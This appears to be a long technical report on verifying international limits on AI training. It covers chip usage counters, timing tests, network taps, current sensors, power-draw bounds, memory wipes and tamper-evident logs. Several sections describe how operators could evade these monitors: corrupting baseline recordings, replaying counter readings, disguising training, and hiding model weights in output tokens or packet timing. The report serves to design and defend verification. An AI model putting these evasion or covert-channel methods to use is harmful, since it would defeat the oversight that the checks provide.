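| Imitating other kinds of work | 18–36% | 99–100% |
| Presenting training as inference | 52–100% | 87–100% |
| Combining several methods | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading training over several chips | 72–100% | Over 99% |
| Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

Once the classifier had trained on examples of a strategy, it detected that strategy every time. Without such training, its lowest detection rate was 42.6%, against evaders who knew how it worked and used a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small fraction of a model's weights.

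Rahman and Tajdari call an evader with inside knowledge a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its software. But in a treaty between rival states, an evader would normally have this knowledge, because the prover would insist on examining any software installed in its data centres. It could then practise evading that software, as Cankaya warns. The bottom row of the table is therefore the best guide to how the method would perform against a state, and even those figures may be too high if the state keeps practising.

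Disguising a run also slows it down. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured four strategies on an Nvidia H200 and found that they cut training speed by 28% to 69%. Rahman and Tajdari believe such losses make evasion uneconomic for the largest models. The losses would matter less near a low cap. If they applied to the cluster of 10,000 H100s, its 2.3-day run would take about three to eight days, a delay that a determined government could easily accept.

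Rahman and Tajdari's experiments were also limited to eight chips at a time, all made by Nvidia, and the results depend on the prover being unable to alter the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that software under the operator's control reads the counters, so an operator could invent readings or replay ones recorded during a permitted job, a problem that no improvement to the classifier would solve.

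Scher and Thiergart propose making classification easier by recording a baseline. Inspectors would get temporary access to the code, watch the prover run an approved workload, and measure the chips' power draw and network activity. Afterwards, they would check only whether the readings stayed close to that baseline, which is simpler than recognising every kind of training. But inspectors would need access again after every major software update, and might struggle to confirm that the code they saw was the code actually running.

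### Timing tests for chips that nobody trusts

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (February 2026), Monfared, Ganji and colleagues tried to do without trustworthy counters. They assumed that an adversary might control both the chip and its host. Their method sends the chip a calculation and times the reply. A chip that is secretly running other work should take longer to reply.

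Researchers built four tests and ran them on Nvidia T4 and H100 chips. The first makes the chip search for an input whose hash meets a set condition, which takes many parallel attempts. The second is a chain of calculations that the chip can only do one after another. The third consists of large matrix multiplications, which compete with AI models for the tensor cores. In these three tests, running a language model on the same chip delayed the chip's replies to the test.

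The fourth test checks what is in the chip's memory. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, asks for a hash that the chip can compute quickly only if the data are still there. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch them over a slower link. In 550 measurements, this added more than 350 milliseconds, enough to tell easily whether the data had been moved. A model with 72 billion parameters displaced some of the data from the chip's memory, and the verifier could detect it from the delay.

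These tests work better on chips that the prover declares idle than on chips doing permitted work. The first three use extra power and slow down any model running alongside them. The memory test uses little power but reserves three-quarters of an H100's memory. A late reply shows that something is occupying the chip, but not whether that work is training. The method can identify the model of chip that replied but not the individual chip, so a hidden H100 could reply in place of a busy one.

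Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would raise false alarms or miss hidden work. They present the tests as a supplement to other evidence, and thresholds still have to be set for each type of hardware.

### Exemptions and older chips

AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, which have no neural network weights to copy. Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish these programs from training. He suggests that the tools that compile scientific programs could sign their output. Every chip could instead save snapshots of its memory and code, so that the parties can work out later which ones came from training. Until one of these methods works, some chips will need an exemption, and the log will support claims only about the rest. Usage counters could help detect training on exempt chips, since the classifier caught at least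 99% of training that imitated other kinds of work. But those tests did not include imitation by someone with inside knowledge of the classifier.

Shavit would also like to exempt some chips for education and small research projects, where the cost of compliance would be prohibitive. To stop operators from combining exempt chips into a large cluster, the parties could restrict the links between them. Scher and Thiergart discuss groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and slow ones outside it. Even one such group, if made up of H100s running at half speed, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months. Slow links are also becoming less of an obstacle to training. Ansari notes that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections.

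Chips already in service are the largest gap in coverage. When Shavit wrote in 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his design needs. The newer H100 can verify its firmware at startup and produce a signed report of what it is running, but Monfared and colleagues note that it has no built-in way to keep a sealed log. For chips that cannot verify their own firmware, Shavit suggests permanently attaching each one to a host processor that can, and letting the host manage the snapshots.

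Counters are much more widely available, because every Nvidia chip since the Pascal generation of 2016 has the nine that Rahman and Tajdari used. They did not test chips from Huawei, Google or AMD, and Huawei's will matter more as China replaces Nvidia's products with its own. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that equipment outside the chip, which does not depend on the chip's design, might cover hardware that lacks built-in security, though they leave open whether it would work in every case.

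## Recording activity from outside the chip

Many recent designs put the recorder on the cables that carry a chip's data or electricity, so that a verifier can add it to existing data centres without relying on the chip's maker.

Cankaya's doubts about shared suppliers also apply to the chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing how it distributes *dopants*, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. The change adds no circuitry and is hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust in nuclear inspections, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. If each side instead uses its own processors to check the other's, both need to trust only simple optical parts, which contain no logic and can be examined by either side.

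### A request's path through a network tap

A *network tap* is a device on a cable that copies or fingerprints the traffic passing through it. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, uses 60 taps to copy and timestamp trading traffic, and telecommunications companies use them for lawful interception.

Cankaya and colleagues would put taps on every link between an AI data centre and the outside world. In their design, which the MIRI working paper builds on, a user's question to a chatbot would take the following path:

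1. The question arrives in encrypted form. A gateway at the edge of the data centre removes the encryption that protected it on the internet.
2. The question enters the tap as one or more *packets*, the small units into which networks divide data. A component called an *active warden* overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.
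3. A processor that the verifier trusts computes a hash of the contents of a group of packets. One group may hold pieces of several users' questions, because the tap does not interpret the data.
4. The hash leaves on a separate optical fibre. A splitter on this fibre gives the prover its copy, which the prover checks against its own record of the traffic.
5. The prover and the verifier each store the hash and note when it arrived.
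6. The chips produce an answer, which leaves through the same tap and is hashed in the same way.
7. The prover keeps the contents of the packets and writes a *manifest*, a list of which hashes belong to which question, answer or file.

The verifier can later pick any of the hashes and demand the data that produced it. A separate computer at the site would then check the data by re-running the computation.

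The simplest optical splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light passes into each. An inspector can check the splitter with a microscope. The design uses splitters wherever one side has to rely on the other's electronics. For example, the verifier's processor could leak the prover's secrets through tiny variations in the timing or brightness of its light pulses. To prevent this, the prover receives each hash, converts it to an electrical signal and sends it out again as new light pulses. Another splitter returns a copy of this new signal to the verifier's processor, so the verifier can confirm that the prover did not alter the hash.

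The prover has to store a lot of data. A chatbot typically sends its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, with about 200 bytes of packaging around each. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. The cluster would send out about 80 gigabytes a second, enough to fill about 350 hard drives of 20 terabytes every day. Cankaya and colleagues still expect storage to be a negligible share of a data centre's cost. The prover could store less if it could regenerate the packaging exactly.

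### Hidden signals in the traffic

A hash commits the prover to its traffic, but the traffic itself could contain a hidden message. For instance, each internet connection starts from an arbitrary sequence number, and a prover could choose these numbers so that together they encode the weights of a secret model.

The active warden replaces such numbers with random ones. A predictable formula would let outsiders hijack connections, though it would be easier to check. If either side chose the random numbers alone, it could use them to send messages. Each side therefore commits to a random number before either reveals one, and the warden combines the two. The result is random as long as at least one side chose honestly, and both sides can use splitters to check that the warden used that result.

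Timing is harder to control. A typical link of 100 gigabits a second can carry about 625,000 small packets in a hundredth of a second. A prover could transmit about 1,900 hidden bits a second by choosing how many packets to send in each interval of that length, and could transmit far more through the order of packets from different connections. The warden would therefore send a fixed number of packets for each connection in each interval, always in the same order.

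The largest remaining channel is the text the model produces. Models choose partly at random among likely next tokens, and small rounding differences between chips can change the choice. A check that re-runs the work must therefore tolerate some differences, and a prover can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves about 0.1 bits per token, or 40 megabits a second for the cluster of 200,000 chips. That is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days if the chips are fully busy and the prover controls every answer. Reproducing the original calculation exactly would close most of this gap. Faked hardware failures could carry only about a thousand bits a day.

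The design does not limit hidden messages entering the data centre. Users' prompts and files vary too much for the warden to standardise, so an operator could hide training data for a secret job among them.

### Work that never leaves the cluster

A tap on the outside cables does not detect secret training, but it makes it hard for the prover to get a large trained model out for use elsewhere. Some valuable results are much smaller, such as a description of a better training method, which might fit into 10 kilobytes. A one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to send through a hidden channel of one kilobit a second, while the description would take 80 seconds.

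Verifiers could also tap the cables inside the data centre. During training, chips constantly exchange the adjustments they are making to the weights, so a large secret run would show up in this traffic. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that the upfront cost of taps on the outside cables would be less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre. Taps on the internal network would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%, even if they only sampled the traffic. Both are well within the 10% that Cankaya thinks operators would accept.

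Internal taps between racks would still miss whatever chips within the same rack send each other. Many of the links within a rack are copper, and passive splitters only work on optical fibre. Tapping copper would need new electronics from the companies that make network switches or signal repeaters, and Cankaya expects developing them to take at least a year before manufacturing could start. Engineers still have to show that splitting the light on the fastest fibre links leaves a strong enough signal for normal use.

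For inference, the parties could more cheaply divide a data centre into groups of a few hundred chips, each group large enough to run a model by itself, and tap the links into and out of each group. A training run that needed more chips than one group holds would have to send its traffic through the taps. The parties could also cap the speed of those links, which would produce no record but would limit what the chips could do unrecorded. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such caps distinguished training from inference.

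None of this works if the prover has another way to communicate with its chips. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) says that taps must intercept "all or almost all communication". The prover might evade them using radio waves, sound or signals on the power cables. Cankaya recommends power-line filters and jammers, and thinks that holding such channels below a few kilobits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them. That limit would protect against the theft of a large model, but a short description could still leak out.

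Nobody has yet built the complete device. A software simulation of the warden by Cankaya and colleagues handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/2,500 of a typical link's capacity. Other researchers have run a warden at full link speed on a programmable network switch, but assumed everyone trusted it. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

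### Detecting hidden training from a chip's current

An electrical sensor can detect some of the work that outside network taps miss, because a chip draws power even when its results stay in the building. Unlike usage counters, the sensor does not rely on the operator's software.

Inspectors could use such a sensor for the baseline check that Scher and Thiergart proposed, in which they record permitted work and later look for departures from it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published the first test of this check with a sensor outside the chip. He clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that measures changing current without touching the wire, around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200. The sensor took about 200,000 readings a second and recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs.

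The declared work consisted of idling and two stages of inference, called *prefill* (reading a prompt) and *decode* (generating the answer). Kimpson disguised the prohibited training in five ways:

- **Time-sharing:** the chip alternates between training and inference.
- **Co-location:** training runs as a second program beside the declared inference and uses its spare capacity.
- **Jitter:** the operator varies the timing of the training steps.
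- **Padding:** the operator pads out the training.
- **Power cap:** the operator lowers the chip's power limit.

The detector was trained only on recordings of declared work. It scores each five-second window of current by how unusual it is compared with those recordings. Kimpson used separate recordings of declared work to set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of their windows exceeded. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of prohibited training under every disguise, and all windows with co-located training. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows.

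Kimpson then ran the detector continuously on recordings from a separate day, with an alarm whenever three of five successive windows looked unusual. The recordings included 188 complete episodes of time-shared training hidden in declared inference, the shortest lasting about five seconds. The detector caught all 188, but an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. For the other 141, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

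The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. The monitor raised no alarms in those 28 minutes, but a test that short cannot rule out a true rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour, which would be unmanageable across a large data centre.

An alarm means that the chip did something the operator had not declared, but that activity may not have been training. When the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. The treaty would therefore have to require operators to declare every kind of work they run, and inspectors would have to record each kind.

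### How the current monitor can fail

The operator controls the chip while inspectors record the declared work, so the operator could corrupt the recordings. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures, which set off alarms during honest work, from silent ones, which do not. When the recordings contained only decode, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. This loud failure would make the monitor useless, but the verifier would notice it.

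The silent failures are more dangerous. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training (18 windows) to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the detector's threshold. This raised the threshold so much that the detector missed every window of one hidden run, the one most like declared work. The detector raised no extra alarms and still flagged more than 99.66% of undisguised training, so a verifier who tested it with undisguised training would have concluded that it was working. Similarly, when training made up 7% of the recordings the detector learned from, the detector missed an entire training run.

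An honest mistake can also make the monitor fail. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings used for learning but included it in those used to set the threshold, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and again gave no sign of a fault. In this case, testing the monitor on ordinary training would have exposed the fault, because it flagged only 0.17% of that training.

Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, make them over several days, and test the monitor with disguised training. A detector based on a single session wrongly flagged 29% of decode from other days. Inspectors who witness the recordings may still struggle to confirm which code is running, as with any baseline check.

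A detector trained elsewhere would avoid this problem, but it may not transfer. Gargiulo and Kulp trained classifiers on electrical current readings from an H200 and reached 97% accuracy on model families absent from the training data. When Kimpson tried two of these classifiers on his own recordings, one flagged all the declared prefill as training, and the other missed the most difficult hidden run entirely.

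All of Kimpson's AI workloads ran on one chip and used one model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. His evasion methods did not adapt to the detector, and they left out the light form of fine-tuning that had been most effective against earlier classifiers. The results show that a good reference recording can expose simple disguises very quickly, but not how the monitor would perform against a state that had practised evading it.

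### How much hidden work a power meter allows

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied a cheater with much more freedom. They asked how many operations an operator could hide from a verifier that knows only the total energy a chip used and what work the operator declared. Their model of a chip's power is

P = r × F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ is the power the chip uses for everything else. The operator can change r without the meter revealing it. Operations on 8-bit numbers take much less energy than operations on 32-bit numbers, for instance, and multiplying zeros takes less than multiplying varied numbers. A few expensive operations can therefore use exactly as much energy as many cheap ones.

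The verifier has to accept any total that honest work could explain, which includes declared work at its most expensive. A cheater runs the declared work as cheaply as possible and spends the difference on hidden work. It can also save on overhead, because the verifier has to allow for the highest plausible P₀. The energy available therefore limits the hidden work to

hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + ΔE₀] / r_hidden

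where r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, ΔE₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead energy, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The bound is the smaller of these two limits, at whatever level of declared work suits the cheater best.

In measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, declared work on 16-bit numbers took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, and hidden work on 8-bit numbers took as little as 0.51. The overhead could vary by 41.2 watts. A cheater can do the most hidden work when declared work occupies 42% of the chip's capacity. Because 8-bit arithmetic runs at double speed, the chip can do 1.16 times as many hidden operations in the other 58% of the time as it could do 16-bit operations in the whole period. The energy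 limit allows the same amount, so the meter rules out almost no hidden work.

This bound assumes that the operator can achieve every favourable condition at once, which may be impossible. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues built pairs of runs that used the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work. The hidden work reached 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true maximum lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

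The calculation also favours the verifier by assuming that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran in the declared number format, which the verifier would have to establish separately. The measurements came from the chip's own energy counter, and an external meter would add uncertainty. More information lowers the bound, as the following table shows. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

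| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper bound on hidden work, as a multiple of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as real language-model calculations that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

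The second row assumes the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, but no method of observing it from outside is ready for use. Without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1. Even the lowest figure, 5.9%, would matter under a strict treaty. If that share of capacity could go unnoticed on each of 10,000 A100s, the hidden work would reach 10²⁴ operations, the cap in the MIRI draft, in about nine weeks.

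The two studies seem to disagree because they use different parts of the electrical signal. Kimpson and colleagues add up the energy and ignore how it varies over time, so they can tell only how much work the chip did. Kimpson's detector ignores the strength of the current and detects its rhythm, which helps to show what kind of work the chip did, because training repeats the same steps. The rhythm can reveal training that hardly changes the total energy used.

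The two studies also assume different opponents. The energy bound allows for the best possible cheater, whereas the 99.9% detection rate applies to five fixed disguises. A skilled operator might find hidden work that fits the energy total and matches the rhythm of inference, and neither study tested this combination. For now, current sensing is more useful for flagging suspicious activity than for proving that a chip did nothing else.

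### Memory challenges and memory wipes

Secret training also leaves evidence in memory, because the chips have to store the new weights between training steps. The verifier can look for this evidence with a *memory challenge*, a timed question about the contents of a machine's memory, like the test that Monfared and colleagues ran on an H100. The verifier can also use a memory challenge to confirm that a chip holds the model the operator declared.

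A *memory wipe* extends that test to all of a machine's memory. The operator fills the entire memory with random-looking data, which leaves no room for a secret model. If the operator then loads only approved models, any secret training must start over after each wipe, unless the operator has moved the new weights elsewhere, which would mean sending them past the taps.

The engineering firm Amodo Design has tested this method. In its *Memory Wipes*, the verifier sends a short starting value from which the machine calculates the data to fill its memory, which is faster than sending all the data over the network. The machine calculates each value from earlier ones, and a cheater that discarded a value would need at least 65,536 steps to recover it. The processor in the test could complete only about 40,900 steps in the millisecond allowed for an answer.

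The first version of the memory wipe would have taken 61 hours to fill 130 gibibytes, because the machine had to calculate about 2,000 times as many values as it stored. Splitting the memory into small sections and filling them in parallel made it much faster. Based on tests on an H200 server, Amodo Design estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, not counting the disks or the time needed for the questions. A daily wipe would then take up about 3% of the chips' time.

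Disks are the main obstacle. The test drive had an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged only about 160 when the engineers filled it completely. At that speed, the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours to fill. The operator also has to wipe every device at the same time, because otherwise it could move a secret model from one device to another. Amodo Design is considering writing to several disks at once and keeping disks separate from the trays.

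A wipe can never cover all of a machine's memory, because the machine needs a basic operating system to carry it out. Amodo Design expects to reduce the unwiped portion to less than one gibibyte. Network switches also have memory, which Amodo Design has not yet worked out how to wipe.

Memory challenges during normal operation would cause less disruption, but they depend on very precise timing. A server can read its own memory in about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching data from a neighbouring server takes one to two microseconds. In principle, the extra delay would show that a machine had fetched its answer from another server. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can detect this difference, and he treats memory challenges as an optional addition to taps.

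### Comparing the methods

Network taps provide the most detailed evidence of what a data centre took in and sent out, and only taps would support a ban on certain uses. Taps on the outside cables miss work whose results stay in the building, but current sensors and memory wipes could cover some of it. Snapshots on the chip remain the most direct way to identify the weights behind a training run.

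Current sensing may also expose secrets. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier research in which outsiders worked out a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions, and a detailed recording of the current might reveal something similar. The table compares the methods against the eight requirements for a log.

| Requirement | On-chip snapshots and counters | Network taps | Power and current sensing | Memory challenges and wipes |
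|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Counters run continuously; snapshots are occasional | All traffic on the tapped links; misses work that stays inside | Continuous | Only at the time of each test |
| Accuracy | Snapshots identify exact weights; counters estimate FLOP | Exact inputs and outputs | Detects undeclared work but does not identify it | Shows what is in memory, or that nothing else is |
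| Attribution | Single chip | Data centre or group of chips | Single chip, if each has a sensor | Group of devices with similar reply times |
| Confidentiality | Verifier gets hashes or usage figures | Verifier gets hashes | Recordings may reveal details of models | Wipes reveal nothing about the work |
| Timeliness | Immediate if chips report to a server | Hashes arrive immediately; checks come later | Seconds | Depends on how often the verifier tests |
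| Cost | Snapshots interrupt large training runs | Under 0.01% of data-centre cost outside, 0.2–1.5% inside | No published estimate for a full site | About 43 minutes per wipe, excluding disks |
| Existing hardware | Counters are common; many chips cannot support snapshots | Yes, though copper links are difficult | Yes, but tested on single chips only | Probably, with a special operating system |
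| No shared trusted supplier | Depends on the chip's maker | Designed for this, but not yet built | Verifier can supply the sensor; prover must inspect it | Verifier need not trust the prover's hardware |

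## Making deletions and alterations of the log detectable

The prover stores most of the log, whichever device writes it, and a prover that has broken the treaty will want to change the entries that show this. Suppose a device writes an entry about a cluster every hour, and the entry for noon on Tuesday records part of a forbidden training run. The prover could delete that entry, replace it with a harmless one, or delete every entry from Tuesday onwards. Cryptographers developed ways to detect such changes long before anyone proposed logs for AI chips, mostly to protect business records and the audit trails of ordinary computers.

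### Building the log step by step

The starting point is to link the entries. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, compared the problem to a laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to remove one without leaving a trace. Their digital equivalent puts a hash of earlier records into each new one, which produces a *hash chain*. In its simplest form,

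Yⱼ = hash(Yⱼ₋₁, entryⱼ)

where Yⱼ is the value of the chain after entry j. If the prover changes, deletes or reorders anything, every later value changes too. A verifier that holds only the latest value, which is 32 bytes long, can therefore detect a change anywhere before it. But if the verifier holds no value from after Tuesday noon, the prover can rewrite the entry and recalculate the rest of the chain.

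To prevent this, the device signs each value. A *digital signature* is a number that the device computes from a message with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The prover cannot sign a replacement chain unless it obtains the secret key, which would let it re-sign the entire history. *Private key of DigiCert Certificate Transparency log compromised* (Böck, 2020) reports a case in which attackers reached the signing key of a public log through a flaw in server-management software.

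Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a scheme that limits the damage from a stolen key by changing the key after every entry. The device starts with a secret A₀. For each entry, it uses the current key Aⱼ to compute a tag that authenticates the chain value, then calculates the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = hash(Aⱼ), and erases the old one. Because the hash cannot be reversed, a thief who extracts the current key can forge later entries but cannot produce valid tags for earlier ones.

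In their scheme, a trusted machine that knows A₀ recalculates all the keys to check the tags. That would not suit rival states, because a verifier that knew A₀ could forge entries and frame the prover. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, describe a public-key alternative that lets the verifier check entries but not create them. They also warn against checking only the last tag. A thief who stole the key on Friday could alter Tuesday's entry, recalculate the chain and attach a valid tag at the end, and only checking Tuesday's own tag would expose the change.

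Cutting off the end of the log, which Ma and Tsudik call a *truncation attack*, is easier still, because the shortened chain is still valid. A counter in each entry exposes a gap in the middle, but it exposes a missing end only if the verifier knows what number the log should have reached. The simplest solution is to write entries at a fixed rate, even when the chip is idle. Ma and Tsudik consider this wasteful for ordinary logs, where events come irregularly, but for an AI chip, an hourly entry would add only 768 bytes of hashes a day. A missing entry would then be suspicious, whereas a week without one of Shavit's weight snapshots would not be suspicious by itself, because they come at random, about once every ten days in his example.

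Finally, the device regularly sends its latest hash to the verifier. Once the verifier has a hash that covers the Tuesday noon entry, even a prover that has stolen every key cannot change that entry unnoticed. Delivery is the strongest of these protections, and the others mainly protect entries written since the last delivery. Schneier and Kelsey say that a machine with a constant, reliable link to a trusted computer would not need their scheme, because it could send each entry as it wrote it. For a treaty log, the device could send hashes instead of entries.

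### Hash trees and short proofs

A chain becomes cumbersome when the verifier wants to check one old entry, because the prover has to supply everything between that entry and the latest hash. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, put this at about 800 megabytes. Their own design did the same job with about 3 kilobytes. It uses a *Merkle tree*, or hash tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains. For eight entries, the device would build the tree as follows:

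1. It hashes each entry, giving h1 to h8.
2. It hashes these in pairs, giving H(1–2), H(3–4), H(5–6) and H(7–8).
3. It hashes the results in pairs, giving H(1–4) and H(5–8).
4. It hashes those two together to get the *root*, which commits the prover to all eight entries.

Suppose the verifier holds the root and asks for entry 3. The prover hands over the entry with an *inclusion proof*, which consists of h4, H(1–2) and H(5–8). The verifier hashes entry 3 and combines the result with h4 to get H(3–4). It combines that with H(1–2) to get H(1–4), and then with H(5–8) to get a root. If this root matches the one it already holds, entry 3 is in the log, in the third position. The verifier has seen only hashes of the other entries.

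Every time the log doubles, the proof grows by one hash. For a log of 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) entries, the proof contains 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. A site with 100,000 chips that each wrote one entry an hour would take about 15 months to write that many entries.

A *consistency proof* shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Say the verifier received a root when the log had three entries, and now receives the root for eight. The old root was the hash of H(1–2) and h3. The prover supplies H(1–2), h3, h4 and H(5–8). The verifier recalculates the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all four. Both calculations use the same hashes for entries 1 to 3, so those entries have not changed. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, show that such a proof needs at most one more hash than the tree has levels. For 2³⁰ entries,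 that is 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

Crosby and Wallach also attach a summary to each point in the tree, such as the largest value among the entries below it. A bank could then give an auditor every transaction above a certain amount and prove that it had left none out. In a chip log, the summary could be the FLOP of the largest job. The verifier could demand every logged job above 10²² FLOP, the threshold for monitoring in the MIRI draft, without opening the smaller ones. This works only if the FLOP figures in the entries are correct.

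These proofs protect a log only if someone checks them. If the prover knows that the verifier will never compare Tuesday's root with Wednesday's, it can alter Tuesday's entries without being detected. Crosby and Wallach therefore insist that every root must have some chance of being audited.

### Lessons from logs of website certificates

The largest test of this technology comes from the web. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate in which a *certification authority* vouches for its identity. An authority that issues one to an impostor puts the bank's customers at risk. Authorities therefore submit certificates to public logs, which website owners can search for any they did not request. This system, called Certificate Transparency, has logged billions of certificates since 2013. According to *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again*, the company SSLMate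 keeps the contents of every log in a 51-terabyte database. A log's size alone should therefore not prevent a treaty from using hash trees.

Each log's operator regularly signs a *tree head*, which contains the root, the number of entries and the time. The operator must add a new certificate within a fixed period called the *maximum merge delay*. It may also give out a tree head as old as that delay, so a bad certificate can be in use for twice the delay before anyone can find it. If a treaty log followed the same rules with a delay of 24 hours, an entry could stay hidden for 48 hours, nearly as long as 10,000 H100s would take to reach the MIRI draft's cap.

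Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 were fatal to the log. Only one came from a security compromise. Poor design caused many of the others, and cosmic rays caused two. In June 2021, a single bit flipped in one hash near the 65.6 millionth entry of a DigiCert log. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, explained that the error could not be fixed because that would require finding data that matched the damaged hash.

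An honest prover could lose a treaty log in the same way, and the result would look like tampering. Two devices could calculate each root separately and compare results before signing, which would catch most such errors. The parties would also need a procedure for closing a damaged log and opening a new one with both sides present.

### Showing different logs to different parties

A prover that controls the signing key could keep two logs. Inspectors at the data centre can compare the log with the chips, so the prover might show them one that includes Tuesday's entry and send foreign governments another that omits it. Each log would pass every check described so far. This is called a *split view*, and the Certificate Transparency standard does not prevent it. Laurie and colleagues write that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms address the problem.

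The recipients can detect this by comparing tree heads, a practice known as *gossip*. Two signed heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove to anyone that the signer cheated or its equipment failed. The accuser can show this proof to other countries, which the basic covert-adversary model does not allow. If the numbers of entries differ, the recipients can demand a consistency proof, which the prover cannot produce if it has shown them conflicting logs.

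Publishing the latest hash also ensures that everyone sees the same one. The company Surety has run a hash chain since 1995 and has printed its current value in the *New York Times*, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). If a state objects that the number of entries in a tree head reveals how busy its data centre is, it could hide this by writing entries at a fixed rate.

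The verifier could be dishonest too and claim that a hash never arrived, so it should sign a receipt for each delivery. In the network-tap design, the prover might drop hashes on their way from the tap to the verifier. Cankaya suggests having the taps sign the roots of hash trees, so that the next root to arrive would expose any missing hashes.

Schneier and Kelsey also propose that machines record each other's latest hashes in their logs. To alter an earlier entry in one log without detection, a cheater would then have to alter every log that had since recorded its hash. This would be useful between data centres in rival countries, but much less so between sites that one government controls.

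### Dating the entries

Whoever controls a logging device also controls its clock, but the verifier can date entries without it. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) explains that a record must have been written after a given moment if it includes something nobody could have predicted before then, and before a given moment if it had already caused an event that others could observe. For example, the verifier could send a random number at nine o'clock for the device to hash into its next entry. If the verifier receives the new root at ten, the device must have written that entry between nine and ten.

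In Cankaya's design, both sides record when the hashes arrive, because a timestamp from the tap could carry secrets in its last digits, which the prover could not check.

These methods show when a log entry was made, but the work it describes may be older. Haber and Stornetta note that a timestamp fixes when something happened only if the stamping is part of the event. They imagine a telephone exchange that cannot connect a call without a hash from the previous one. A network tap that hashes data in transit comes close to this, but if an operator types up a list of jobs in the evening, the timestamp dates only the list.

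### Lost connections and air-gapped sites

If the connection fails, the device can keep writing entries. When the connection returns, the device sends the newest root with a consistency proof from the last root delivered, which shows that nothing from before the failure has changed. Only the changing keys and the counter protect entries written during the failure.

Schneier and Kelsey suggest that a machine should report more often if its designers expect attackers to take it over more often. A treaty would have to set a maximum time between reports that reflects its rules, and a week would be too long under the MIRI draft's cap. Chips could stop working if they go longer than this without reporting, much as in the version of Shavit's design where a chip waits for a server to acknowledge each hash. But anyone able to cut the cable could then shut down the data centre.

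Some military sites will have no outside connection. For machines without one, Schneier and Kelsey suggest sending the log's opening messages by courier, or reading a hash aloud over the telephone. They shorten the hash to 20 decimal digits to make it easier to read, but warn that this gives only partial protection. There are 10²⁰ such numbers, so a prover that tried about 10¹⁰ variations of its records could expect to find two with the same number. An AI cluster could do that almost at once. A treaty should use the full SHA-256 hash, whose 64 characters take perhaps a minute to read out. Inspectors could also bring a fresh random number on each visit and leave with the latest root, though the verifier would then learn of changes only at each visit.

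### How long to keep the records

The verifier has little to store. A tree head with a typical 64-byte signature is about 112 bytes, so storing one a minute for ten years takes less than 600 megabytes. The prover has to store more because it must keep the underlying data, without which the verifier can't use the hashes to check compliance.

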